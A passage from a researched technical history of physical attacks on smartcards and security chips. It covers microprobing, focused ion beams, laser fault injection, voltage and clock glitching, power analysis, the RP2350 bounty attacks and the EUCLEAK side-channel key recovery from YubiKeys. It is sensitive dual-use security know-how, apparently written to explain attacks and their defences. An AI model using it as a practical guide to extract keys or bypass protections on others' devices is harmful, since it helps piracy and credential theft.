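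A designer could make a circuit element work differently from how it looks by using a hole in an insulating layer or the doping of the silicon. Anderson and Kuhn judged that careful layer-by-layer etching would reveal the hole, and that a technique from the Cavendish group would reveal the doping. The group coated the bare silicon with a very thin film of metal such as gold, which forms a diode with the silicon. An electron beam can then show the type of dopant underneath. Unusual gate designs offered little protection, since an attacker could work out each design once and add it to his recognition software.

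The Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, went further in hiding its circuit. The factory built each chip from an unclassified design, then altered tiny links inside it to create a secret algorithm and a key for that device. The links were made of amorphous silicon, which made them harder to see under a microscope. After studying published electron micrographs, Anderson and Kuhn concluded that an attacker could still recover the secrets by cutting through the chip and examining the cut edges. A source they considered reliable had also told them that at least one US chipmaker reverse-engineered the chip soon after its launch.

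The links protected an algorithm shared by all the chips and a key unique to each. Cutting up one chip would reveal the algorithm, but an attacker would have to repeat the work to get each chip's key.

Designers still use these ideas. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, lists camouflaged standard cells and logic locking among the available defences. Logic locking adds gates that make the circuit give wrong results until it receives a key. While the key is kept off the chip, an attacker can't get it by opening the chip. If the chip has to store the key, the attacker needs to extract it from memory as well as photograph the circuit.

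Disguised cells are also a concern for people who inspect chips for sabotage. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers a saboteur who replaces a standard cell with one that looks much the same, and inspectors who check electron micrographs with image-matching software. The paper notes that some electron microscopy methods can reveal differences in doping, but assumes they would be very difficult to apply to these substitutions. Anderson and Kuhn were confident that inspection could detect doping tricks, but they based this on much larger transistors.

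### Modern chips and automated recognition

Optical imaging was sufficient for the smartcards of the 1990s, whose smallest features were 0.5 to 1 micrometre across. Features on newer chips are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so reverse engineers use scanning electron microscopes. Each image shows only a small area near the surface, so one layer may require up to a thousand images, according to Hepp and colleagues.

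Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware and described how researchers turn such images into a netlist. Software joins the images of each layer and lines up the layers. It then marks the wires, vertical connections and transistors, identifies the gates and traces the connections between them. Older programs used brightness thresholds and compared each patch with a library of known cells. Many newer ones use neural networks trained on images labelled by people.

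Labelling is slow, so researchers also generate artificial training images from chip layouts or adapt general image-recognition models. A network trained on one chip often performs poorly on another because materials, shapes and microscope settings vary. Dust or uneven etching can make the software join two wires or miss a connection. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and note that perfect results still require several specimens of the same chip.

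A correct netlist can still be hard to understand because it may contain an enormous number of unnamed gates, with no indication of where one function ends and another begins. Analysts use software to group closely connected gates, find the buses and compare blocks with known designs.

Manufacturers label chip generations, or nodes, in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a denser chip. Most papers in the review that worked on chips and gave a node covered 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFET chips, which arrived around 2012 and have transistors that rise above the surface in thin fins. None covered the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later.

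Public research probably understates what the best-equipped organisations can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that the equipment can cost millions of dollars and is mostly used in practice for national security and checking supply chains. But published success rates should be treated with caution. When Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had released, they could reproduce the main results with only seven.

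### X-ray images

X-rays pass through many layers, so they can map a chip's wiring without etching. Current X-ray lenses can't focus finely enough to show the smallest features, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through a beam in small overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each position. A computer calculates an image that fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan.

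At the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, a group that included Mirko Holler and Manuel Guizar-Sicairos imaged a chip at a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017. Tomas Aidukas joined them for a new project that began in 2021, and in 2024 the group reported a resolution of 4 nanometres. According to *X-ray world record*, an announcement from EPFL, one of the Swiss universities involved, the resolution had been limited by a slight wobble in the beam that blurred the image during each exposure. The team switched to bursts of very short exposures, used software to sort them by beam position, and added together those that matched.

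The team scanned only a piece less than 5 micrometres across, which they cut with a focused ion beam from a chip that EPFL describes as state-of-the-art, although EPFL calls the method non-destructive. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the scan took 40 hours, which an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce to one. A smartcard chip of 25 square millimetres has about 1.3 million times the area, so scanning all of it would take nearly 6,000 years at 40 hours a piece, or about 145 years at one hour. An attacker who knows where to look would need only a small part of the chip, and an older smartcard would not need such fine resolution.

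Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-rays can image an intact die, the bare piece of silicon inside a package, but that the methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They plan to save time by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips.

Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, worked on the calculation instead. They scanned a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, with its die exposed and thinned, at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. The usual method, which reconstructs each view separately before combining them, failed because of errors in the recorded beam positions. Their program recovered the chip's structure by fitting a single three-dimensional model to all the scattering patterns at once. The model was built from overlapping blobs of adjustable size and shape, and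 needed about one-fifteenth as many numbers as a grid of tiny cubes.

These experiments used synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes scans made with a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which produced X-rays by firing electrons at a platinum film on the back of a thinned 130 nm chip. In just over 10 hours, the team scanned a patch of roughly 25 by 10 micrometres at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, fine enough to show wires 160 nanometres wide. An earlier detector had taken about 240 hours for the same region. The team estimated that under two hours would have given comparable quality. At 10 hours a patch, a 25-square-millimetre chip would still take more than a century.

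An X-ray map shows the wires and transistors but not the charge stored in EEPROM, so an attacker who wants a subscriber's keys still needs a working chip.

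## Reading secrets from a working chip: probes, ion beams and lasers

A pirate who has photographed a card's program still has to get the keys out of a working chip's EEPROM. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn judged it impractical to read a security chip's memory cell by cell, except for ROM. Pirates could instead read the keys from the bus as the processor fetched them. An 8-kilobyte EEPROM has 65,536 cells, but in an eight-bit chip all their contents pass over eight data lines.

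### Needles on the bus

Microprobing means touching the wires of a running chip with fine needles to read or drive their signals. Kömmerling and Kuhn used tungsten hairs sharpened to a point less than 0.1 micrometres across, which could rest on a bus line without damaging it. They fired a laser through the microscope to remove a patch of the passivation layer just large enough to expose one line. The small hole kept the needle off neighbouring lines and steadied it against vibration. A computer powered the chip through its ordinary contacts, sent it messages and recorded the signals from the needles.

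In 1999, a complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the most expensive cost over a hundred thousand. A new laser cutter cost about the same. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble everything second-hand for under $10,000. The buyer could start without the laser, since a vibrating needle can also break through the chip's coating.

The bus has more than 20 lines, each perhaps a micrometre wide, and it is hard to keep that many needles in place at once. Attackers therefore used two to four needles and made the card repeat the same transaction many times. If a bus has 16 address lines and 8 data lines, an attacker with four needles can keep one on the same line and move the other three between runs, covering the remaining 23 lines in eight runs. With two needles, he would need 23 runs. If he sends the card identical messages each time, the processor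 accesses the same addresses in the same order. He can then use the line recorded in every run to align the recordings in time and work out what the whole bus carried.

Anderson and Kuhn mention that some testing laboratories avoided the repetition by using sets of nine microprobes, which could read a card's bus while the card ran at normal speed.

### Why the cards could not refuse a replay

Joining recordings works only if the card does the same thing every time. A pay-TV card normally did, since it had to give the same control word for the same broadcast message. An attacker could record one genuine exchange and replay it to the card as often as needed.

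A designer could prevent this by numbering the messages and having the card refuse any number it had already seen. But the card would have to remember the latest number when it lost power, so it would have to write to the EEPROM for every message. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, some cards handled over 1,000 exchanges an hour, and an EEPROM cell survived between 10⁴ and 10⁶ writes. A counter that wrote to the same cell each time would therefore last:

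- at worst, 10⁴ writes ÷ 10³ writes an hour = 10 hours;
- at best, 10⁶ writes ÷ 10³ writes an hour = 1,000 hours.

A subscriber who watched for four hours a day would wear out the worst card in less than three days and the best in about eight months. Keeping the count in RAM would avoid the wear, but an attacker could reset it by cutting the power. In principle, a designer could have made the counter last a hundred times longer by spreading it over a hundred cells, though this would have used more of the card's scarce memory. Kömmerling and Kuhn expected ferroelectric memory, which survives more than 10⁹ writes, to solve the problem. At 1,000 writes an hour, that is over a century of continuous viewing.

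Even without a counter, replaying a transaction exposes only the memory the card reads during that transaction. Some bank cards read their most important keys only after checking that they were connected to a real cash machine. Pay-TV designers began to put many keys and variations of the algorithm on each card and switch between them every few weeks. The card did not read a new variation until it received a signed message from the broadcaster, so an attacker could not learn it early by watching the bus.

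Some programmers accidentally removed this protection. They had the card add up its entire memory after every reset to check that nobody had altered it, which sent every byte over the bus. Kömmerling and Kuhn were surprised that the smartcard literature had recommended such checks as a defence against attackers who rewrote memory.

### Stepping through every address

Attackers used the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, to read the whole memory without the card software's help. The counter normally goes up by one as the processor works through the program, but a jump, call or return instruction loads a different address into it. If the attacker stops those instructions from taking effect, the counter keeps rising and the processor fetches the contents of one address after another. The card's software cannot protect this data because the processor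 is no longer following the program.

Kömmerling and Kuhn found that opening the right metal connection with a laser often made the processor step through its memory addresses in a known order. In many smartcard processors, holding a signal with a single probe had the same result. The attacker then no longer had to record the address lines. He could read the whole memory by placing one more needle on each of the eight data lines in turn and restarting the chip each time.

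Some pay-TV pirates used a focused ion beam to disconnect almost all of the processor from the bus. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the only parts they left connected were the EEPROM and a part that could generate addresses, such as the program counter. This gave the pirates all the code and data, including keys the broadcaster had not yet activated, whereas a recording of normal operation shows only the instructions the card happened to execute.

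The method later became cheap enough for hobbyists. In their 2012 conference talk *Low-Cost Chip Microprobing*, Maier and Nohl called it linear code extraction and described doing it with two needles. One needle froze the circuit that passes new instructions to the processor, so the processor repeated one instruction while its program counter rose. The other read the data lines one at a time. Their basic set-up was an old microscope for €2,000, a device for positioning the needle for €300 and about €120 of parts. The old microscope left only 2 millimetres between the lens and the chip, compared with 2 centimetres on a proper probing microscope.

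Maier and Nohl wanted to let more people examine devices whose manufacturers increasingly controlled what owners could do with them. They claimed success only for simple controllers and said smartcards required a focused ion beam. Smartcard designers could also block this method with a program counter that can step through only a short stretch of memory without a jump, as Kömmerling and Kuhn had proposed.

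### Blown fuses

Like attackers, manufacturers need to see inside a complex circuit using only a few needles. About 5 per cent of microcontrollers come off the production line faulty, so manufacturers have to test every chip. Designers therefore include a test circuit that gives direct access to the bus through small pads on the chip or through its normal contacts.

An ordinary microcontroller keeps its test circuit after testing. On smartcard chips, the factory usually disabled it by blowing a fuse, a narrow strip of polysilicon, but this left the rest of the circuit intact. Attackers bridged the gap in the fuse with microprobes or a focused ion beam, then used the test circuit to read out the entire memory. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended building essential parts of the test circuit in the narrow strips between chips on the silicon wafer, which the saw destroys when it cuts the chips apart.

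Some microcontrollers were even easier to unlock, and Anderson and Kuhn called attacks on them almost trivial. These chips stored the setting that prevented reading in a memory cell that ultraviolet light could erase, far enough from the rest of the memory for an attacker to illuminate that cell alone.

### Focused ion beams

The smartcard chips of the 1990s had only two layers of metal, so attackers could reach the bus with a needle and a laser. Later chips had thinner lines under more metal. A focused ion beam (FIB) machine holds the chip in a vacuum and fires gallium ions at it in a beam as narrow as 5 to 10 nanometres. The beam removes material where it strikes. If the operator injects a suitable gas, the beam breaks down the gas and deposits metal or insulator instead.

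Attackers mainly used FIBs to make buried wires accessible to ordinary needles. The operator drills down to the wire, fills the hole with platinum and deposits a pad several micrometres wide on the surface. The hole can be 12 times as deep as it is wide, so it can pass between the wires of the upper layers, including those of a sensor mesh, without touching them. The machine can find its position to within 0.15 micrometres even on a polished chip with no visible landmarks.

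An attacker can also use a FIB to prevent a chip from erasing its secrets. A chip that generates its own programming voltage needs capacitors large enough to recognise under a microscope. Anderson and Kuhn pointed out that an attacker who destroyed these capacitors could investigate the chip without risk of erasing the EEPROM.

In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn wrote that a focused ion beam (FIB) machine cost several million dollars. Three years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that a modern one cost less than half a million. Prices are unlikely to have fallen that far in three years, so the difference probably reflects different models or better information. By 1999 over a hundred organisations had a FIB, and many companies rented out time on one for a few hundred dollars an hour.

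The price of a FIB in dollars has changed little since then. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) puts the purchase price at several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run it. The University of Washington charged commercial users $200 an hour for the machine and another $165 for a member of staff. Consumer prices in the United States nearly doubled between 1999 and 2025, so renting a FIB has become cheaper in real terms, though newer chips can need more hours of work.

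Attackers could also read signals without a needle by using an electron beam tester, a modified electron microscope that shows the voltage on a wire as brightness. Kömmerling and Kuhn found the tester convenient if the attacker could slow the chip's clock to below 100 kilohertz or make the chip repeat the same transaction continuously. At a card's normal speed of 3.5 megahertz, the tester could barely follow one line in real time, let alone the whole bus.

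### The Infineon chip

By 2010, manufacturers of security chips were encrypting memory contents, so a needle on the wires leading from the memory would pick up only encrypted data. In February of that year, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small company that analysed chip security, showed how he had read one of these chips.

Tarnovsky's target belonged to Infineon's SLE 66PE family. Manufacturers used these chips in satellite television equipment and the Xbox 360 games console, and as Trusted Platform Modules, which store encryption keys in computers. His slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), describe the general difficulties of such chips, which had features smaller than 220 nanometres, at least four layers of metal, and an internal clock that ran independently of the one supplied by the reader.

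Tarnovsky looked for the place where the data had to be unencrypted. The processor core cannot execute encrypted instructions, so the chip decrypts them before they reach the core. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), a report on his talk, described how he bought chips for pennies apiece, stripped them layer by layer and combined the microscope images in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. He used a focused ion beam (FIB) to get past the sensor mesh, then placed a needle on the bus inside the core.

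He could read instructions there, but he had to avoid traps in the chip's software. In CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, he said the chip was like "a ticking time bomb" if he made a mistake. He said he had obtained almost all the code and could get any key on the chip, though he still had questions about how the chip worked.

Redmond Magazine and CBS News reported that the work took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reported about nine. Tarnovsky estimated that the reverse engineering would cost $200,000 commercially, but said he could now open another chip of the same type in six or seven hours. At the University of Washington's 2025 rate for a FIB and operator, seven hours would cost about $2,600.

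Infineon did not dispute the attack. It told CBS News that it had known when it tested the chip that such an attack was possible, and that the skill required would limit the number of victims. Each attack also opened only one computer, which would limit the damage where every chip held different keys. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for these modules, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

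### Light and the back of the chip

Infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker can look at the transistors from the back of the chip, where no metal wiring is in the way. Anderson and Kuhn described a technique from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories that used an infrared laser from behind to read whether individual transistors were on or off. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn described how a laboratory could grind the silicon down to a few tens of micrometres and use a FIB to reach a chosen transistor from the back. They thought that pirates had probably not yet done this. By 2012, Maier and Nohl reported that attackers were becoming more interested in the back because designers had concentrated their defences on the front.

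Light can also change what a chip does. It frees electrons in the silicon, so a transistor under a bright spot conducts briefly when it should be off. Skorobogatov and Anderson demonstrated this in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002) on the PIC16F84, a common microcontroller with 68 bytes of RAM. They had little money for equipment, so they bought a second-hand camera flashgun for $30 and taped it to a probing station's microscope. Aluminium foil with a hole in it narrowed the light to a small spot.

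They could set any chosen bit of the RAM to 1 or 0 by moving the spot of light. They also mapped each address to its memory cell by changing cells one at a time and downloading the memory after each flash. The attack was semi-invasive because it left the passivation layer intact. The flashgun changed data rather than reading it, but they noted that an attacker could use it to write a short program into RAM that would output the chip's secrets.

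The $30 cost did not include the probing station, and the microcontroller Skorobogatov and Anderson attacked was not a smartcard. They said they understood that the technique worked against at least one smartcard then on the market, but they withheld the details, partly because of American copyright law. They also delayed announcing the attack until they had developed a defence.

Laser probing reads signals without changing them. The voltage on a transistor slightly alters the infrared light it reflects, so an attacker can scan a laser over the back of the chip and look for transistors that switch at a particular frequency. He can then hold the laser on one of them and record its signal. Semiconductor laboratories developed this technique to find faults in their own chips. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2016) say in *No Place to Hide* that they were the first to use it to attack a secure chip.

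They and later teams worked on field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, chips whose circuit the customer defines by loading a file each time the chip starts. The file often contains valuable designs, so the manufacturer lets customers encrypt it and store the key on the chip. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked this encryption on a chip with 28-nanometre features. They located the lines that carried the file after the chip had decrypted it and read the data there, as Tarnovsky had done with a needle, so they did not have to look for the key.

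Tajik and colleagues attacked a Kintex-7 chip made by Xilinx. The chip needed no preparation, not even removal from its package, according to University of Florida lecture slides (*Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications*, 2021). Tajik's team estimated that an attacker would need less than 10 working days for the optical analysis and reverse engineering. The recording itself took 43 minutes, according to a summary from TU Graz (2021). *The Unpatchable Silicon*, a 2021 paper on a purely electronic attack against the same family of chips, noted that the laser equipment was expensive.

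Thermal laser stimulation can recover a stored key. The laser warms a small spot on the memory, which changes the chip's supply current, and the attacker can work out the stored bits from a map of those changes. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used this technique against keys in battery-backed RAM on a Xilinx chip. They informed the manufacturer in December 2017 and warned that all chips with this type of memory were unprotected in principle.

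Zeroisation works only if the device detects the attack. The laser reads the key from the back of the chip while the battery is still connected, so a defence would need a sensor that detects the laser or its heat.

### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, invited attacks on its RP2350 chip and published the results, which most chip manufacturers do not do. The RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller that the company launched in August 2024. Raspberry Pi stored a secret in the chip's one-time programmable memory, switched on its protections and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract the secret within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize.

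By then Raspberry Pi had four valid entries, and it paid $20,000 for each. Its *Security through transparency* describes these attacks and a fifth by Hextree, a company it had hired to test the chip. All five required physical access.

Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the chip's one-time memory at the right moment during startup, so the chip used a fixed test pattern instead of the lock settings stored there. The pattern happened to turn on two disabled processor cores and the debugging connection, which let him read the secret easily. Marius Muench glitched the supply voltage to make the chip skip an instruction and run his code without checking its signature. The project took him several months and many failed approaches. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses from a small coil, which can disturb one part of the chip without triggering its glitch detectors.

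Kévin Courdesses used a laser system he had built himself. He ground away part of the package to expose the back of the chip and fired a pulse just before the chip calculated the value it uses to check a program's signature. The pulse made the chip calculate the value from a different, correctly signed program, so the check passed and the chip ran his own code. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), home-made systems such as his have brought the cost below €1,000. Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated the cost and complexity of such attacks and the effectiveness of its glitch detectors.

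In each of these attacks, the secret was on the chip in readable form, protected only by a setting or a software decision that the attackers defeated. Raspberry Pi suggested settings that would block Muench's attack and Hextree's, but said it could not fix the other two until it revised the chip.

### Bits that a microscope cannot see

The security company IOActive won the remaining prize by reading the memory cells directly, without running the chip. The RP2350 stores its secrets in antifuses. To write a 1, the chip applies a high voltage that breaks through an insulating layer about a nanometre thick and makes it conduct. The damage is too small for an ordinary electron microscope to show. One supplier had advertised that detecting the state of such a memory by physical attack was "virtually impossible".

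An attacker could cut out each cell and examine it in a more powerful transmission electron microscope, but the IOActive team, led by Zonenberg, received a quote of just over $3,000 per specimen. At that price, reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

Researchers used a focused ion beam (FIB) as a microscope. They polished the chip until the contacts to the memory cells were exposed, then scanned it with the beam, which charges whatever it hits. The charge drains away through a cell that contains a 1, so its contact appears bright. A cell that contains a 0 doesn't let the charge drain, so its contact appears dark. Each image showed many cells, with enough contrast for software to read the bits.

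The team spent about three days and two chips working out which cell corresponded to which address, using test patterns they wrote themselves. With that mapping, an attacker needs only one specimen of the target chip, about a day to prepare it and a few hours on a focused ion beam (FIB) machine. The team estimated that the FIB time would cost a few thousand dollars.

The cells came in pairs that shared a contact, and the image showed only whether at least one of the two contained a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore described the extraction as "almost" demonstrated. An attacker could still recover a whole key if the designer had stored it in one cell of each pair and left the other blank. Storing the opposite bit beside each bit of the key would hide it, because every contact would appear bright. Zonenberg and colleagues recommended this as a temporary measure, though they expected an attacker to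 find a way to read the two cells separately.

The attack works on an unpowered chip, so sensors and alarms that need power cannot interrupt it. It also weakens Kömmerling and Kuhn's observation that reading memory cells directly was impractical. Zonenberg and colleagues note that another team had already used an electron microscope to read flash memory with 350-nanometre features.

Their slides conclude that any secret in on-chip memory "can and will be extracted", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one type of memory in one cheap microcontroller. They had ruled out testing many smartcard chips because manufacturers supply them only under confidentiality agreements, which also means that less is publicly known about the best-protected chips. But their result did overturn the common assumption that antifuses are safe. At least one well-known security testing company had relied on it,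 while assuming that attackers could read flash memory and ROM.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the winners and Hextree's Thomas Roth, proposed further defences for the chip. Zonenberg and colleagues recommended encrypting the stored secrets with a circuit scattered among millions of other gates, so that an attacker would first have to find and understand that circuit. This would make the secrets much harder to read from a chip that isn't running, but a running chip would still have to decrypt them before use, which was the weakness Tarnovsky exploited.

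They considered it more effective to give each device its own key, or to use public-key cryptography so that the device need not store a valuable long-lived secret. The signature check on the RP2350 already works this way. The chip stores only a hash of the public key that verifies a program, so an attacker who reads the hash cannot sign programs for other chips. But if a manufacturer encrypts the software in all its products with the same key, that key is still a global secret.

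## Attacks from outside the package: glitches, current traces and the memory bus

Aedan Cullen and Marius Muench won their RP2350 prizes by disturbing the chip's power supply, without opening its package. Smartcards are even more exposed to this kind of attack because the holder controls the clock as well as the power. The holder can also measure the current the card draws.

### Why a glitch makes a processor go wrong

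Kömmerling and Kuhn describe a processor as a few hundred flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, with logic gates between them. At every tick of the clock, the flip-flops take in new values, and the gates use these to calculate the values for the next tick. Every transistor and wire takes time to charge or discharge, so signals that pass through more gates arrive later. The manufacturer limits the clock speed so that even the slowest signal arrives before the next tick.

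A glitch briefly upsets this timing. If an attacker sends a clock tick too early, flip-flops at the end of fast paths take in new values, while those at the end of slow paths take in old ones. The processor then continues with a mixture of new and old bits, and if these reach the circuits that interpret instructions, it carries out a different instruction from the one in the program. A sudden change in the supply voltage can do the same, because it shifts the threshold between 0 and 1 in the flip-flops.

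An attacker can't predict which glitch will cause which wrong instruction. But Anderson and Kuhn note that each flip-flop samples its input at a nearly fixed moment for a given chip, voltage and temperature, so a glitch that works once will tend to work again. He can therefore search systematically. Their example is a routine that most security processors need, the one that sends an answer out through the serial port:

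1. Set a pointer to the start of the answer and a counter to its length.
2. If the counter is zero, stop.
3. Send the byte at the pointer.
4. Move the pointer forward by one and reduce the counter by one.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the answer is 8 bytes long. Normally the counter falls from 8 to 0 and the routine stops. If a glitch spoils the test in step 2 just as the counter reaches zero, the card sends a ninth byte and then subtracts one from zero. In an eight-bit counter the result is 255, so the card sends another 255 bytes before the counter next reaches zero. These bytes come from whatever follows the answer in memory and may include keys. The attacker can repeat the glitch to get the rest.

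Sky's 07 card had exposed its memory in much the same way because its programmers forgot to check a length byte. A glitch can cause the same failure in a correct program.

To find the right glitch, the attacker resets the card, sends it the same signals at exactly the same times, and tries a different disturbance on each run. He knows he has succeeded when the card sends one byte too many.

Kömmerling and Kuhn were particularly interested in conditional jumps, the instructions that choose between two paths through a program. A card may run thousands of instructions to check a signature, but a single jump then decides whether to act on the result. An attacker who uses a glitch to skip that decision doesn't have to break the cryptography. Glitches can also cut a loop short. Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, and a cipher that stops after one round is easy to break.

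A programmer can try to avoid depending on any one instruction. Anderson and Kuhn mention a senior Cambridge computer scientist who recalled that, on the unreliable machines of the 1950s, a prudent programmer who had just cleared all but three bits of a number would then check that it was no greater than seven. Such repetition helps against an attacker who can spoil only one instruction per run. But for some widely used card processors, Kömmerling and Kuhn found combinations of clock and power disturbances that advanced the program counter by one and changed nothing else. An attacker could use these to skip any instructions he chose, including the extra checks. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that software alone could do little about this.

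Some chips failed under much cruder attacks, such as lowering the supply voltage. According to Anderson and Kuhn, a short voltage drop sometimes released the security lock of the DS5000, a Dallas Semiconductor processor, without erasing its secrets. At least one card created its cryptographic keys with a random number generator that produced almost nothing but 1s when the voltage fell slightly, so anyone who could lower the voltage at that moment could practically guess the key. Many chips had voltage sensors, but these often missed very brief disturbances.

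### What the supply current reveals

An attacker can also measure the card's current without interfering with its signals. A chip's transistors draw almost no current while they hold a steady value. When a gate switches, it briefly creates a short circuit between the supply lines, and more current flows to charge or discharge the wires it drives. The bus has the largest wires and the strongest drivers, so its switching is some of the easiest to detect. Kömmerling and Kuhn put a small resistor in the card's power supply and found that each bus line that changed added roughly 0.5 to 1 milliamp at a predictable moment after the clock tick. An ordinary measuring circuit could therefore estimate how many lines had changed.

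Suppose all eight data lines are at 0 and the processor then fetches one byte of a key. If three lines change, the byte is one of the 56, out of 256 possible bytes, that contain exactly three 1s. If all eight change, the attacker knows the byte exactly. On average, the number of lines that change supplies about 2.5 of the byte's 8 bits of information. If an attacker gets this count for all eight bytes of a 64-bit key, he has about 44 bits left to find, few enough for a computer to try every possibility.

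The attacker can often learn more by making the card repeat the transaction many times and averaging the measurements, which cancels random noise and reveals signals that never cross the bus. Kömmerling and Kuhn singled out the carry flag, a single bit in the processor that stores the bit pushed off the end when a number is shifted. Many ciphers prepare their keys by shifting them, so the bits of the key pass through this flag one after another. Even if the flag itself is too faint to measure, a program may do different things depending on its value, and the attacker can see the difference in the current.

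Different instructions also draw recognisably different amounts of current, so an attacker can reconstruct parts of an algorithm and tell in real time where the program has got to, which helps him aim a glitch. A programmer might insert a random delay before an important test so that nobody can predict when it will run, but the attacker can tell from the current when the delay is over. For this reason Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended making the card's internal clock irregular.

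### One expensive study, many cheap attacks

An attacker planning a glitch must know which instruction to disrupt and when the processor reaches it. He usually learns this from the card's program, which is why pay-TV pirates opened a few chips before they designed a quick non-invasive attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that they had seen this sequence many times. The non-invasive attack needed only a small circuit board with special software, which the attacker could build into what looked like a normal card reader.

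Glitching saves an attacker the most when every card holds different keys. Christopher Tarnovsky estimated that his study of the Infineon chip would have cost $200,000 commercially. Spread over 10,000 such chips, that is $20 each. But if each chip also needed seven hours on a rented focused ion beam machine, at about $2,600 per chip, the total would be about $26 million. A glitch that works in seconds would avoid almost all of that expense, though it saves a pirate little when a broadcaster's cards share a global secret.

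The cheap attack works only on the processor and software version the attacker designed it for. If the issuer changes the program, the important instruction may run at a different time, and the attacker has to adjust his timing. But the equipment is easy to update, and by then he already understands the processor.

### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, followed the same sequence without opening the chip's circuits. Roche, who works for the small French security company NinjaLab, attacked the YubiKey 5, a USB device that people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites. The device holds a private key for each website. The website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with that key, and the website verifies the signature with the matching public key. An Infineon SLE78 security chip in the device does the signing and never releases the private keys.

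The chip uses a signature method called ECDSA, which produces two numbers, r and s. The second comes from this formula:

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, N is a fixed public number, and k is a random number that the chip uses once and discards. The device sends out r and s, and anyone who knows the message can calculate h. If an attacker also learns k for just one signature, he can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

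d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N

To calculate k⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo N, Infineon's software used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which consists of a series of divisions. With N = 17 and k = 5, for example, the divisions are:

- 17 = 3 × 5 + 2
- 5 = 2 × 2 + 1
- 2 = 2 × 1 + 0

The quotients are 3, 2 and 2. Anyone who knows them can work backwards to find that k is 5, because 3 + 1/(2 + 1/2) = 17/5. The real calculation uses numbers of up to 256 bits and takes well over a hundred divisions. Infineon's software took slightly different times for different quotients. Roche recorded the chip's magnetic field with a coil half a millimetre across, held above the chip. The recording showed each division and gave partial information about its quotient. A program then searched for a value of k that fitted the whole series.

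Infineon's one precaution was to have the chip multiply k by a random number, or mask, before the divisions, so the recording revealed only the masked value. But the mask was an odd 32-bit number, which leaves about 2 billion possibilities. An attacker can work out the k that each mask implies and test it against r. A known mathematical shortcut reduces the search to tens of thousands of steps.

Roche could not have tested his theories on a YubiKey, because nobody can choose or read the keys inside one. He bought a cheap programmable smartcard, the Feitian A22, which contained a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys. The card could also verify signatures, which requires the same series of divisions. Since verification involves no secret, Infineon had left out the mask there, and Roche could compare his recordings with numbers he knew. The work took two years, with long pauses.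 He abandoned it in the summer of 2023 and resumed in early 2024.

The attack on an actual YubiKey was much quicker. Roche recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. He picked the six easiest to interpret, and five of them gave him the private key. Matching the recorded patterns by hand took him almost 24 hours, but he thought better software could do it in under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope costing another €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have worked.

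To carry out the attack, a thief must open the device's plastic case, then close it and return the device if the owner isn't to notice. Roche estimated that the thief would need the device for less than an hour, but he did not work out a reliable way to open and close the case. The thief also needs the victim's password if the website asks for one, and must make a separate recording for each website. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the official severity score as 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the devices protect them from fake websites, a far more common danger.

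*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat the work in two weeks. The company had no time to order a commercial probe, so Kondziela made one from thin cable and a piece of copper tube. He captured the signal and could see the divisions in it, but ran out of time before recovering a key. His result confirms that improvised equipment can capture the signal, but it doesn't show how long recovering a key would take somebody who starts from Roche's published report.

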